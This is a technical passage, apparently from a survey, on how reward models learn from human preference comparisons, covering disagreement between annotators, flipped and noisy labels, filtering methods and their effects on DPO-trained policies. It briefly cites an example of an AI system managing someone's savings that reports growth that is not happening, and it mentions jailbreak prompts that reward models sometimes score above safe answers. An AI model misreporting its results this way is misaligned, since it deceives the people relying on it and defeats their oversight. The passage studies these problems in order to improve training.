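Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not part of the reward model's input. In the Pell Grant example, the hidden context is the user's income. It can also be the instructions that the judge received. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, people chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but the input to a reward model trained on both does not indicate which criterion they used.

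The fitted rewards provably rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a reward model that can assign any reward to any response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that sparse data and the need to generalise across prompts obscure the rule in practice.

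Shirali and colleagues show what this can do with three equally large groups of readers, who give a summary these rewards:

| Readers | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want detail | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Want brevity | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Slightly prefer the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, yet it wins 50.3% of the votes against either of the others, so the fitted reward ranks it first. Its lead is only 0.01. The more serious problem is that the three nearly even votes don't show the strong preferences that two thirds of the readers have. If readers never chose at random, the medium summary would win two thirds of its comparisons and lead by 0.69.

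No method can recover the average from such votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges who never choose at random. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows Bradley–Terry and calculate how much average reward can be lost when everyone provides one comparison. If nobody's preference can be stronger than a gap of 5, then for every method there are populations in which it achieves only about 40% of the highest possible average reward.

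### How trained reward models treat disputed pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators chose different responses, with at least one having more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and inferred the likely causes, often several for one pair, without asking the annotators. Differences in length appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. Factual and other errors, which some annotators may have missed, appeared in only 14% and 24%.

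Zhang and colleagues found that trained reward models gave disputed pairs gaps much like those of pairs on which people agreed, although in theory an evenly disputed pair should get a gap near zero. With a Bradley–Terry model trained on every individual MultiPref label, a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen undisputed one only 44% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

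A likely explanation is that the models generalise from features such as length. If most annotators prefer longer answers, the model learns to reward length, even on pairs where length is what people disagree about. A small estimated gap could therefore mean that people see little difference between the answers or that they disagree about which is better, and they may also disagree when the estimated gap is large.

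### Telling the three kinds apart

Several changes to how developers collect or use labels can help, but each addresses only some of the causes. The table shows the expected result of each change when the original vote was nearly even.

| Change | Close pair | Hidden pair | Disputed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give judges more time or better evidence | Vote stays near even | Vote moves towards the better response | Preferences still conflict |
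| Ask the same judge again | Judge often switches | Judge often switches | Judge usually repeats the choice |
| Let judges declare a tie | Many ties | Many ties | Few ties |
| Fit separate reward models for groups | Small gaps in every group | Small gaps in every group | Opposite gaps |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between random choices, lasting disagreement and concealed ties. Asking the same judge twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. Two different judges would disagree 43% of the time both in a population where everyone has a gap of 0.81 and in the population split between +4 and −4. A single judge asked twice would switch 43% of the time in the first population but only 3.5% of the time in the second. Adding a tie option then shows how many choices were concealed ties.

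There is little data on how often judges change their choices, and it is mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They chose the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first rated it "much better" and 59% when "slightly better". The overall rate is no higher than the agreement between different people in many datasets, which suggests that much of the disagreement between people does not reflect lasting differences in preference. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, suggests that disagreement is more lasting. One annotator repeated 750 comparisons and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, while different annotators agreed on only 66.9%. But this was one person, who may have remembered some of the videos.

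Repeating a comparison can also mislead. A judge who knows no medicine may choose the more confident of two explanations every time, which will look like a settled preference. Neither repeats nor ties can distinguish close pairs from pairs whose difference the judge misses, because the judge behaves the same way in both cases.

### Learning from judges who disagree

Once repeated comparisons have revealed a dispute, a developer who wants the average gap needs to know how strongly each side feels. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of times each person compares the same pair need only grow with the logarithm of 1/g, where g is the smallest difference in average reward that the developer wants to detect.

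Taking each person's log-odds fails because a person who always makes the same choice has infinite log-odds. One of Aiyer and Shao's solutions replaces the logarithm of each count n with the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. A person who picks the first response in three of four trials gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 0.83. In the 70–30 example, where the average gap is 1.6, this method would give 1.10 on average with ten repeats per person and 1.50 with fifty. Few people would judge the same pair fifty times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user across all pairs.

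Shirali and colleagues propose a correction that needs only two labels from each person. It estimates how much gaps vary between people and uses this to adjust DPO's predicted choice probabilities. In a simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, and the corrected version moved towards those with the highest average reward. But the adjustment is an approximation meant for mild disagreement. In the 70–30 example, even with the true average and variance, it would predict a 21% vote for the first response, when the actual vote is 69%.

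They also found an exact method for cases where the developer knows the groups and gets a label from each one on every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Suppose two equally large groups have gaps of 1 and −5. The odds that both choose the first response rather than both choosing the second are e¹ × e⁻⁵ = e⁻⁴. Dividing the log-odds of −4 by the number of groups gives −2, the correct average. But the groups would disagree 73% of the time, and the method discards all of those labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must also discard every label on which the groups disagree.

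The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF pairs with simulated judges who preferred long, short or medium texts. The reward model's ranking matched the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. The comparison favoured the new method because they redrew the labels for each pair until all three judges agreed.

Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the rewards avoids discarding labels. It takes more training and storage, and it requires groups whose members want similar things.

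When nobody recorded the groups, a reward model can still indicate that a response is contentious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. They tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard model trained on all of HH-RLHF gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one 25% of the time. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. However, a wide range can come from conflicting goals, random choices or differences that only some judges noticed, and the range alone does not show which.

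### Helping judges see the difference

None of these methods helps with a hidden pair, because the labels don't contain the missing information. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses models with a separate multiplier for each judge as baselines. These models can give less weight to careless judges, who choose almost at random even where others agree, but they cannot detect a flaw that nearly everyone misses.

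Giving judges more time helps if they could find the flaw themselves; otherwise, better evidence helps. For example, judges comparing two programs might need to see the results of running them. Lang and colleagues describe an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing when they are not. A bank statement would expose this, but spending more time rereading the report would not.

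Xing leaves experiments on time, evidence and AI assistance to future work. A simple experiment would randomly assign judges to see a near-even pair with or without the test results. If the vote was 52% without the results and 90% with them, the original gap of 0.08 mostly reflected judges' failure to notice the difference. If the vote was 52% in both groups, the pair could be close, judges could disagree about which is better, or the tests could have missed a hidden difference.

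Xing also recommends recording response times, which revealed far more about the size of the gap than the choices did in the experiment with tilted bars. Response times are less useful for hidden pairs, because inattention slows a decision just as a small difference does. A judge who never notices that one program deletes files will take as long to decide as a judge comparing two programs that both work.

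## Using reward models to find weak and wrong labels

Repeated votes, tie options and response times require a developer to collect new data. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training reward models on the existing labels, then using the estimated reward gaps to judge those same labels. The method picks out many labels that an independent judge would reject. But it can't tell a wrong label from an honest minority vote, and some of the corrections based on it replace the preference strength in the data with the reward models' estimates.

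### Ten models and three examples

Wang and colleagues set aside 10% of the roughly 170,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest. All ten started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and were trained for one pass over the same labels, each in a different random order. Each model then scored both responses in every comparison, and the researchers subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. For each comparison, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten differences.

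A positive mean indicates that the models agree with the label, and a negative mean indicates that they score the rejected response higher despite having been trained on that label.

| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 |
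| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The first label is probably wrong. A gap of −5.86, read as log-odds, means that about one person in 350 would choose "That's a tough one" over the advice. The running pair is close to a tie, and the last label looks right.

The spread across the ten models was fairly stable for pairs with middling mean gaps and rose towards both extremes, so the models disagreed most about the size of the largest gaps. The spread measures only how much an estimate depends on the order of the training data, and cannot detect a mistake that all ten models learn from the same labels.

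The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training comparisons, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of possible labelling errors. But randomness in people's choices could produce the same figure. If the true gap were 1.1 on every pair, people would choose the less preferred response 25% of the time, even with no wrong labels. That gap would also fit the 63% rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers.

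### Checking the labels with GPT-4

To test the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation comparisons, which the reward models had not seen in training. They sorted these comparisons by mean gap and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 95.6% of the time in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the group with gaps closest to zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest gaps.

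The mean gap therefore predicts well which response GPT-4 will prefer, but this is different from finding labels that someone recorded wrongly. If the true gap is 3, 5% of people honestly choose the less preferred response. Their labels are not mistakes, but an accurate reward model would assign them a gap of −3, and a second judge would agree with them only 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training comparisons into ten equal groups by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups ranked validation pairs worse than chance. Those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the remaining six learned useful preferences. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made them about as useful as ordinary data.

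Honest minority votes could also explain this result. Suppose 100 people split 80 to 20 over a pair, and a developer trains a model only on the 20 minority labels. The model will learn the opposite of the majority's preference, and reversing those labels will teach it the majority's preference.

### Flipping, margins and soft labels

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group's later tests of several ways to use the mean gap in training. The simplest is to flip the labels with the lowest mean gaps.

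Another is to add an adaptive margin, which asks for a wider gap where the ten models found a stronger preference. For this to work, the margin m has to be inside the logistic function, as it is in the margin loss for graded labels:

−log σ(Δ − m)

The push on the gap is then 1 − σ(Δ − m). At an estimated gap of 1, a margin of 1 raises the push from 0.27 to 0.50, so the gap keeps growing for longer. Both papers instead print the loss for a comparison as

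−[log σ(Δ) − m]

Here the margin only adds a constant. It comes from reward models that have already finished training, so its derivative is zero and the new model would learn the same thing without it. The researchers report different training curves with the margin, so they presumably put it inside the function in their code, as Meta did for Llama 2.

As with graded labels, a margin can widen the reward gap between two responses even when people's preference between them hasn't changed. For a pair that splits 80 to 20, a margin of 1 on every vote raises the best-fitting gap from 1.39 to about 2.15.

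Wang and colleagues' margins also have a sign, because a label that contradicts the ten models has a negative mean gap. With signed margins, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the votes plus the margin. If the ten models estimate the 80–20 pair perfectly, the margin is 1.39 and the gap doubles to 2.77. Doubling every gap would do little harm, because a developer could double β as well. But any error in the estimate is also added to the new gap, and more votes can't remove it. If people split evenly and the margin is 2, the gap is 2, so the margin imposes a preference strength that the votes don't support. A margin based on grades that people reported themselves would at least add information that the choices lack.

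Soft labels go further. Ordinary label smoothing moves every label towards an even split by the same amount, whereas this version sets each label to the probability that the ten models imply. With M for the mean gap, the loss has the same form as the probability loss for graded labels:

−σ(M) log σ(Δ) − (1 − σ(M)) log σ(−Δ)

This loss is lowest when Δ equals M, so the new reward model learns to copy the average of the ten models. The human label now matters only through its earlier influence on those models.

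The next table shows the best-fitting gap for the 80–20 pair under each treatment. The flipping column is for a developer who flips every label that contradicts the ten models.

| Mean gap from the ten models | Ordinary loss | Flipping | Signed margin | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (correct) | 1.39 | infinite | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| 2.77 (too large) | 1.39 | infinite | 4.16 | 2.77 |
| −1.39 (wrong direction) | 1.39 | infinite, wrong direction | 0 | −1.39 |

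Soft labels preserve preference strength if the ten models have estimated it correctly. None of the treatments improves on the ordinary loss for this pair, because the votes already determine the gap. The treatments can only help on pairs with few votes or wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the treatments produce better chatbots by training policies with each reward model and having GPT-4-turbo compare their responses with those of a policy trained in the ordinary way. Each cell shows wins and losses out of 100 prompts, and the rest were ties.

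| Treatment | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Flipping helped most with harmful requests, where Wang and colleagues suspect the labels are especially noisy. Neither flipping nor the margin improved helpfulness on its own. On Arena-Hard, the treated policies scored 52.0% to 55.3% against 50% for the ordinary one, but their answers were also 5% to 14% longer, and language-model judges often favour longer answers.

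On the original human validation labels, however, ordinary training reached a higher peak accuracy than flipping or soft labels did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting noise, but a model can't predict random mistakes in labels it has never seen. The differences were only a few percentage points and may be due to chance. If they are real, the flipped labels contained something predictable about how these annotators choose, such as a bias or a preference that GPT-4 doesn't share.

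### Judging labels with models that learned from them

The most obvious objection is that the method is circular. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the longer response even when the shorter one is better. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward length. It will give a negative gap to the 30% of labels that were right, and flipping those would make every label in these comparisons wrong. Averaging ten models won't help if all ten were trained on the same biased labels.

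A reward model can find many random labeling mistakes even when it was trained on them, because they have no pattern to learn. If someone clicks on the wrong response, correct labels on similar pairs will usually outweigh that click. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset at random, trained an ordinary reward model on the result and picked out the 40% of labels with the highest loss. Of these, 78% were labels they had reversed, compared with 40% for a random selection. Flipping all the selected labels would have cut the share of reversed labels from 40% to about 18%.

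A reward model can find randomly flipped labels even after training on them. The experiment doesn't address biases that annotators share, which are harder to find. GPT-4's agreement with the ten models is some evidence that they learned more than the annotators' quirks, but GPT-4 may have similar biases, including a preference for longer answers.

A developer can also use a reward model that was not trained on the suspect labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) does this for several public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and finds a "non-negligible number" of pairs in which the rejected response gets the higher reward. This avoids the circularity, but when the model and a label disagree, either could be wrong.

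### Honest minority votes

Flipping also destroys information about preference strength. If a developer flips the 20 minority votes on an 80–20 pair, the vote becomes 100 to 0 and the best-fitting gap becomes infinite. The same happens to a 95–5 pair, so the two pairs become indistinguishable, although their original gaps were 1.39 and 2.94. Flipping only half of the minority votes on the 80–20 pair would still raise its gap to 2.20.

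It can be hard to tell whether an individual label is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues list a comparison in which someone has just bought their first cat and asks what they need. The chosen response is "What do you want to know?" The rejected one mentions food, warmth and safety, then digresses into questions about the person's other animals. They class this label as unreliable, but a reasonable person could prefer the short question.

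One argument for flipping labels is that a label contradicting a very large gap is much more likely to be a mistake than one contradicting a small gap. The table assumes that 5% of labels are random flips and that the developer knows the true gap.

| True gap | Labels that favour the less preferred response | Share of those labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
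| 3 | 9% | 51% |
| 5 | 6% | 89% |

On these assumptions, the "That's a tough one" label is about 95% likely to be a flip, so correcting it makes sense. Flipping every label with a negative mean gap would mostly reverse honest votes on close pairs. The noisy-label likelihood distinguishes likely flips from these honest votes without changing any labels, though it too needs a flip rate. If a model has memorised labels and inflated its gaps, honest minority votes will look like mistakes under either approach.

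A developer who only needs to rank responses can worry less, since flipping minority votes leaves the majority's choice in place.

### Keeping only the strong pairs, or only the weak ones

A developer can also discard some comparisons instead of changing their labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, point out that a single label is a poor estimate of a choice probability. They calculate that estimating an 80% preference to within ten percentage points takes 62 labels. They argue that a single label causes the least error when nearly everyone would agree, so developers should keep the pairs with large preference differences.

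Their method trains an initial reward model, drops the pairs with the smallest absolute gaps, and trains a new model on the rest. Because it ignores the sign, a pair with a large negative gap, like the one about studying, would stay in the data with its label unchanged.

The mathematical argument for this has a gap in it. It multiplies an average that depends on people's choice probabilities by an average that depends on reward gaps, as if the two were unrelated, although Lin and colleagues calculate the probabilities from the gaps. Without that step, the difference between the loss with one label for the better response and the loss with the true choice rates is

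(1 − σ(Δ)) × Δ

This is zero when the gap is zero, peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3, and falls to 0.03 at a gap of 5. The argument therefore supports keeping very strong pairs but gives no reason to drop the weakest ones.

The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each. On the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time and gave the same answer all twelve times for more than half of the pairs. On the 20% with the smallest gaps, it matched the labels less than half the time and gave the same answer all twelve times for fewer than 40% of the pairs.

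They then trained policies on different shares of the data and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The table gives each approach's best win rate and the share of data kept.

| Model | All data | Random selection | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% kept) | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% kept) | 89.8% (60% kept) |
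| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% kept) | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90% kept) | 73.6% (60% kept) |

Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps beat random selection by 6 to 11 points in all four cases, although both methods' scores are inflated because the best share of data to keep was picked after seeing the results. Performance tended to fall when the researchers kept less than about half of the data, which they attribute to the model learning an oversimplified preference.

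The selected data raised the reward models' "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model's reward gaps imply for the human choice, but did not make the models more accurate on test pairs. Wider gaps alone can raise this average when most rankings are right, so the models may only have become more confident.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, arguing that a model learns most from pairs that are hard for it. They compute the gaps with a separate language model already trained on preferences. Because they rank pairs by the signed gap, they first keep those whose labels most strongly contradict that model, which are the labels Wang and colleagues would flip.

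On four datasets, reward models trained on the selected 10% of the data scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on a random 10%, though training on all the data was better on three of the four. DPO training on the selected Skywork pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.1% for training on the full dataset.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Three of Qi and colleagues' four datasets have synthetic labels, and a small or negative gap there may often mean that the label is correct and the other model gets it wrong. In HH-RLHF, it more often means that the choice was close or the label is doubtful. The gap alone can't distinguish these cases, so a rule that works on one dataset may discard the best examples in another.

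### Two reward models instead of one

If a reward model selects its own training data, it keeps the labels that fit its current mistakes and so reinforces those mistakes. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues' method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side. In each batch of comparisons, each model selects the 70% to 80% of labels with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. Both models work through the data from the largest gaps to the smallest, which keeps them at a similar level.

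The researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF with different shares of the labels flipped at random. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the full method and for versions with parts removed.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Large gaps first, no selection | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model selects its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
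| Two models select for each other, no ordering | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

A model that selected its own data did worse than one that trained on all the data, starting with the large gaps, which supports the worry about circularity. Combining two independently trained models gave only 68.8% with no added flips, so having a second model doesn't explain the benefit by itself. The full method also found flipped labels more reliably. At the 40% flip rate, 83% of its highest-loss labels were flips, compared with 78% for ordinary training.

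The improvement was smaller on held-out labels from HH-RLHF, at 4.3 points with no added flips and 1.1 points with 40% flipped. The results also depend on how much data each model discards. With 40% of labels flipped, discarding 30% of the data gave 74.4% on RewardBench, while discarding 10% or 40% gave 69.8%.

Exchanging selections between the two models can stop each from reinforcing its own accidental mistakes. It doesn't protect against a bias in the labels that both models learn, and the experiments tested only random label flips. It also doesn't protect honest minority votes. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair and no label was wrong, discarding the 20% of labels with the highest loss could remove every minority vote, along with the information about how large the reward gaps should be.

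Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the flip rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. A developer could also send the pairs with suspicious labels to new judges instead of flipping those labels automatically. If eight of ten new judges disagree with the original label, it could easily be an honest minority vote, and the gap between the two responses is probably moderate. If all ten disagree, the label is much more likely to be a mistake.

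## What a distorted gap does to the trained policy

Checking suspicious labels costs money, so a developer needs to know how much harm they would do if left in the data. Even when the reward model still ranks every pair correctly, randomly flipped labels change how far training moves the policy on each prompt. They also change which prompts get better responses when training can't improve the responses to all of them.

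### When a lower β is enough

A lower β can undo noise that shrinks all gaps by the same factor. A developer who sets a KL budget, a fixed limit on the average KL divergence from the starting model, doesn't need to know how much the gaps shrank. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward within that limit.

But flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones, so no single β is right for both. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses on each of two prompts. The better response's reward is higher by 1 on one prompt and by 3 on the other. At a flip rate of 20%, the estimated gaps are 0.57 and 1.22. The table shows how often the best policy would give the better response.

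| Gaps used in training | β | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Estimated | 1 | 64% | 77% |
| Estimated | 0.57 | 73% | 89% |
| Estimated | 0.41 | 80% | 95% |
| Estimated | 0.46 (same KL budget as the top row) | 78% | 93% |

Leaving β at 1 loses about 40% of the improvement in average true reward. Choosing β to match the clean policy's KL budget loses only about 0.5%, even though the policy goes slightly too far on the weak preference and not quite far enough on the strong one. In this example, where the policy can treat each prompt separately, a well-chosen β recovers nearly all of the lost improvement.

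### When improving one prompt rules out another

Real policies use the same weights for every prompt, so improving one answer can mean giving up an improvement elsewhere. Suppose training can either fix one answer, where the gap is 4, or slightly improve three others, where each gap is 1. The true totals are 4 and 3, so fixing the one answer is better. At a flip rate of 20%, the estimated totals are 1.32 and 1.71, so training favours the three small improvements, even though the reward model has ordered every pair correctly. Changing β doesn't help, because it rescales both totals by the same factor.

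In this example, a flip rate of just under 5% is enough to reverse the decision, but only because the alternatives are fairly close. If there were two small improvements instead of three, training would still fix the one answer. The distortion grows with the size of the gap. An answer with a true gap of 8 should outweigh seven small improvements, but it would not outweigh three if 20% of the labels were flipped.

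A loss that corrects for the true flip rate would restore the totals of 4 and 3. The ramp loss could lead to the wrong decision even with clean labels, because it would let the reward model give all four pairs a gap of 1.

### What the right order guarantees

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the rewards are correctly ordered, the best policy has a higher average true reward than the starting model. The theorem assumes that the starting model gives every response some probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward.

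The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that rises with the learned reward. If the learned reward ranks responses correctly, the responses that become more likely have higher true rewards than those that become less likely, so the average true reward increases. The increase equals the covariance between the true reward and the factor over the starting model's responses, which is positive because the two rise together.

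The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase. Every policy in the table above improves on the starting model, including the one that lost 40% of the possible gain. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. Suppose two responses start at even odds with a true gap of 0.1, β is 1, and the reward model has memorised a label and estimates a gap of 4. The policy will give the better response 98% of the time. This raises the average true reward by about 0.05 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.60, so the policy is worse than the starting model by the developer's objective.

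The guarantee also doesn't cover trade-offs between prompts. If a change to the shared weights improves three answers by 1 each and worsens another by 4, the true total falls by 1. With 20% of labels flipped, the estimated total rises by 0.39, so training would favour the change. Whitfill and Slocum found that DPO raised the loss on about a quarter of held-out comparisons, which suggests that training does make some answers worse, although it doesn't show how often flipped labels are the reason.

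A reward model trained on limited data will also order some pairs incorrectly. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy barely changed, but the reward model's preference reversed on 11% of pairs. Nearly as many pairs must therefore have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### How small gaps slow training

So far we have assumed that the policy is optimal for a given reward, but actual training takes many small steps and usually stops before reaching that optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that the speed of training depends on the reward variance, which is how much the reward varies across the policy's responses to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two responses drawn at random from the policy. If the rewards are nearly equal, shifting probability between responses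 barely changes the expected reward, so the gradient almost vanishes.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. They also show that a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly.

In the example with two prompts, the flips reduce the reward variance to about a third of its clean value on the prompt with a gap of 1, and to about a sixth on the prompt with a gap of 3. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that the expected progress each update makes on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. These results suggest that flips slow learning most on prompts where people's preferences are strongest.

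Developers often normalise rewards to a common scale before training, which cancels any shrinkage that affects all gaps equally but doesn't restore the balance between prompts. Some algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, usually divide each prompt's rewards by their spread. This prevents the slowdown but also discards the difference between prompts with strong and weak preferences, even when the labels are clean.

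To test the effect of variance, Razin and colleagues used a large public reward model as the true reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several substitutes for it. One substitute ranked every response correctly but with much smaller gaps between rewards. Five others were ordinary reward models that ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but their rewards had three to six times the variance of the accurate substitute's after normalisation. Training on the accurate substitute raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on an ordinary reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

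After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the substitute reward models' variance and −0.28 with their accuracy on the policy's own responses, though these figures come from only a handful of models. With longer training, the advantage of high variance didn't last, and the true reward under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

The researchers compressed the gaps deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of flipped labels. It does show that correct rankings aren't enough for fast training, although they are enough for picking the best of several responses.

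High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) constructs a case in which the true reward first draws the policy towards a mediocre response. Once the policy gives that response nearly every time, the variance collapses and learning stalls. An erroneous reward with lower initial variance leads the policy straight to the best response.

### Win rates after researchers add noise

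In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report the most systematic early experiments. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue, and treated its scores as the true rewards. A smaller language model produced eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with different amounts of noise, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and measured how often its new responses had a higher true reward than the starting model's.

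They generated noise in three ways:

- Random noise flips each label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(Δ/γ), where a higher temperature γ makes choices more random.
- Gaussian noise adds a bell-curve error to each response's reward and then picks the higher total.

The type of noise made no significant difference at a given noise rate. When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy at a noise rate of 45%, but training on entirely random labels made it worse than the starting model.

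Flipped labels cap the estimated gaps, which helps explain why the decline steepens. Under this cap, training can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β), where ε is the flip rate. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.5. The table also gives the limit for a β of 0.1, which other researchers often use.

| Flip rate | Largest estimated gap | Largest change in odds, β = 0.5 | Largest change in odds, β = 0.1 |
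|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 81 times | 3.5 billion times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 16 times | 1 million times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 5.4 times | 4,800 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.3 times | 58 times |
| 45% | 0.20 | 1.5 times | 7.4 times |

With β at 0.5, a policy can still change a great deal when 20% of the training labels are flipped, but very little when 45% are. These limits assume that training fits the labels perfectly, whereas in practice it fits them only roughly.

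Raising β generally didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate, although Gao and colleagues had expected stronger regularisation to limit the damage. A higher dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, did significant harm. Shrinkage explains the result for β, because noisy labels have already made the gaps too small and a higher β reduces their effect further. Unreliable estimates are a reason to raise β, but that reason evidently didn't outweigh the shrinkage here.

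At a temperature of 1, the formula for what they call stochastic noise is the Bradley–Terry model, so this noise isn't error in the Bradley–Terry sense. They measured the noise rate as the share of labels that contradict the true reward, which at that temperature is 20–25% for summaries and 25–30% for dialogue. A judge who follows Bradley–Terry exactly would therefore seem to get at least a fifth of the labels wrong.

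A higher temperature divides every gap by the same number. For summaries, a temperature of 2.5 produced a noise rate of 35%. With unlimited data, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 would completely undo this scaling. No single β can undo the distortion from random flips, so equal win rates at the same noise rate don't mean that the two kinds of noise distort the gaps in the same way.

Filtering the data helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the true reward implied a clear preference. Requiring at least 80% confidence improved the win rate at every noise rate, even though it removed more than half of the pairs. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because this filter used the true rewards, which developers don't have.

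### Why other experiments find less damage, or more

Nishimori and colleagues found much smaller losses. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, after flipping up to 40% of the labels. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than a reference response. The table gives the average win rates over ten runs.

| Training method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
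|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Unbiased loss | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

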